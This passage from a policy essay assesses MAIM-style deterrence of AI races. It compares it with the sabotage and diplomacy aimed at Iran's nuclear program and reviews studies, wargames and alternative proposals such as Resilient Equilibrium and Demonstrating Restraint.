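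The largest verified reduction in Iran's nuclear program came through negotiation. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium, limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted close inspection. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Threats of force may have helped bring Iran to negotiate, but so did sanctions, and Iran received relief from them in return for the limits. This is close to the route from deterrence to verified limits that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for.

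The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. Sabotage resumed in 2020, with an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant in July and the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November. In April 2021, an attack cut the power at Natanz. Within a week, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and close to weapons grade. Its president presented this as a response to the attack.

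By June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten weapons. Israel attacked on June 13, and on June 22 American bombers hit the main enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and facilities at Isfahan. A ceasefire began two days later.

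The strikes did serious physical damage. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. But Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and by November the inspectors still could not verify what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60%. As a result, the attackers knew less about what was left of the program. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and Iran's retaliation reached Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

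Iran never built a bomb during these years, so supporters of MAIM can call the campaign a partial success. But the campaign took more than two decades, and the program kept growing despite repeated sabotage. Iran's clearest steps back followed exposure, a specific red line and a negotiated deal.

Barnett and Scher mention two more precedents for sabotage, the Allied campaign against Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyber operations against North Korea. Neither shows a state giving up a nuclear weapons effort because of a threat. Germany decided in 1942 not to make an all-out effort to build a bomb, before Norwegian saboteurs damaged the heavy-water plant that supplied its research. North Korea went on to test nuclear weapons.

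### How Iran differs from the United States and China

Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Israel and the United States could bomb its facilities without risking a nuclear reply. They would probably have acted much more cautiously against a country able to destroy their cities. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before China had a bomb, but decided against it. An attack became even more dangerous after China tested a bomb in 1964.

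Nuclear weapons might also reduce the reward for racing. In a paper commissioned for Perry World House and RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. If the value of winning in the payoff example fell from 100 to 70, and sabotage still caused 10 of extra damage, a 50% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter racing, instead of 80%. But the rival would also have less reason to risk a war to prevent the other state from winning.

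The direction of the attack is also different. Israel is widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, and the United States has the world's most powerful armed forces. They attacked a weaker country to stop it from catching up. In MAIM's central case, China would attack a country ahead of it to stop that country from gaining a monopoly. Such an attack is riskier because the target is stronger.

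Iran's enrichment was also easier to define and measure than AI research. Inspectors could weigh uranium and test how enriched it was, and diplomats could bargain over a single number, such as 20% or 60%. Iran had a handful of main enrichment sites under state control, and its treaty obligations made hidden work a violation. AI research has no such agreed measure and no treaty forbidding it. Two decades of red lines, inspections and sabotage produced mixed results in Iran, and the same tools will probably be harder to use on AI.

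### Studies and exercises on preventive attack

The difference between attacking a follower and attacking a leader matters in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025). They developed a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence. The paper concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to fight to preserve its monopoly on such AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion but refers to "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war.

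This is a problem for MAIM, because MAIM expects sabotage to prevent a monopoly. If Burdette and Demelash are right, both states have a reason to race, because the leader has less to fear while it is still racing and the follower has more to fear once the leader has won. However, their study concerns political incentives and is not a statistical forecast, and covert sabotage could still be frequent even if war is unlikely.

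Simulated crises produce more aggressive behavior. Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which teams play governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. This fits MAIM's forecast of attacks, but an attack would also mean that the threat had failed to restrain the leader.

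RAND has used exercises to study how American policymakers might react. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants responded to a fictional AI crisis called Two Moonshots. Those who expected a large advantage for the first country to develop artificial general intelligence favored a more aggressive response. The same belief would make their own country less willing to give up a race. Because players risk nothing themselves and the designers decide which attacks work, such exercises are more useful for studying how people reason than for estimating how often governments would attack.

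### Alternatives to a threat of sabotage

Several researchers have looked for ways to avoid war without asking governments to threaten each other's AI projects. Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign projects and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt, for example by dispersing data centers, adding backups and defending critical infrastructure.

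Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace, because it requires each side to stay exposed to a first strike instead of making such a strike futile. He therefore prefers to protect data centers, while Hendrycks and colleagues advise leaving them vulnerable. They would reply that a state with a well-protected project could race to dominance without fear of interruption.

Which of them is right depends partly on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the other. He wrote in February 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. Later that year METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That finding is consistent with Mazarr's view, since small steps can come quickly, but faster steps would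 give the two governments less time to adapt under his strategy. He acknowledges that leaders who expect a sudden, decisive advantage might attack even if that expectation is wrong.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar. Its goal is to get through the transition without a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. If that worked, a rival's lead would be less frightening, so Washington would have less reason to attack or to race recklessly. However, the strategy would do little about the danger of losing control of AI, because a country cannot ride out a disaster caused by its own developers the way it can ride out an attack on its data centers.

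In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that the United States builds powerful AI first. They use "restraint" to mean a promise not to use that AI to threaten another country's survival, whereas MAIM's restraint premise is about not building it. Such a promise is hard to make believable. Public commitments can help, because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but the damage has to outweigh what an aggressive government would gain from dominance. If the gain is worth 100 and the damage is 20, such a government would make the promise and break it later.

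Patell and Guest identify two reasons American promises would be especially hard to believe. A country with overwhelming power would no longer need other countries' goodwill, so consequences that restrain it today might not restrain it then. Its leaders could also change, or the same leaders could become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Their more practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and changing who can authorize the military use of AI. Their more speculative ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

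Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss the possibility of trust without considering how a state might earn it. A real adversary would be unsure whether AI can provide the power to dominate it, whether the United States will get that power, and how the United States would use it. Partial reassurance might therefore be enough, though Patell and Guest do not claim that the United States could fully reassure an adversary that was certain it faced domination. In the earlier example, Beijing would accept up to a 14% chance of war to prevent a very likely American victory. If American assurances halved its estimate of the chance of domination, both with and without sabotage, it should accept at most a 7% chance of war.
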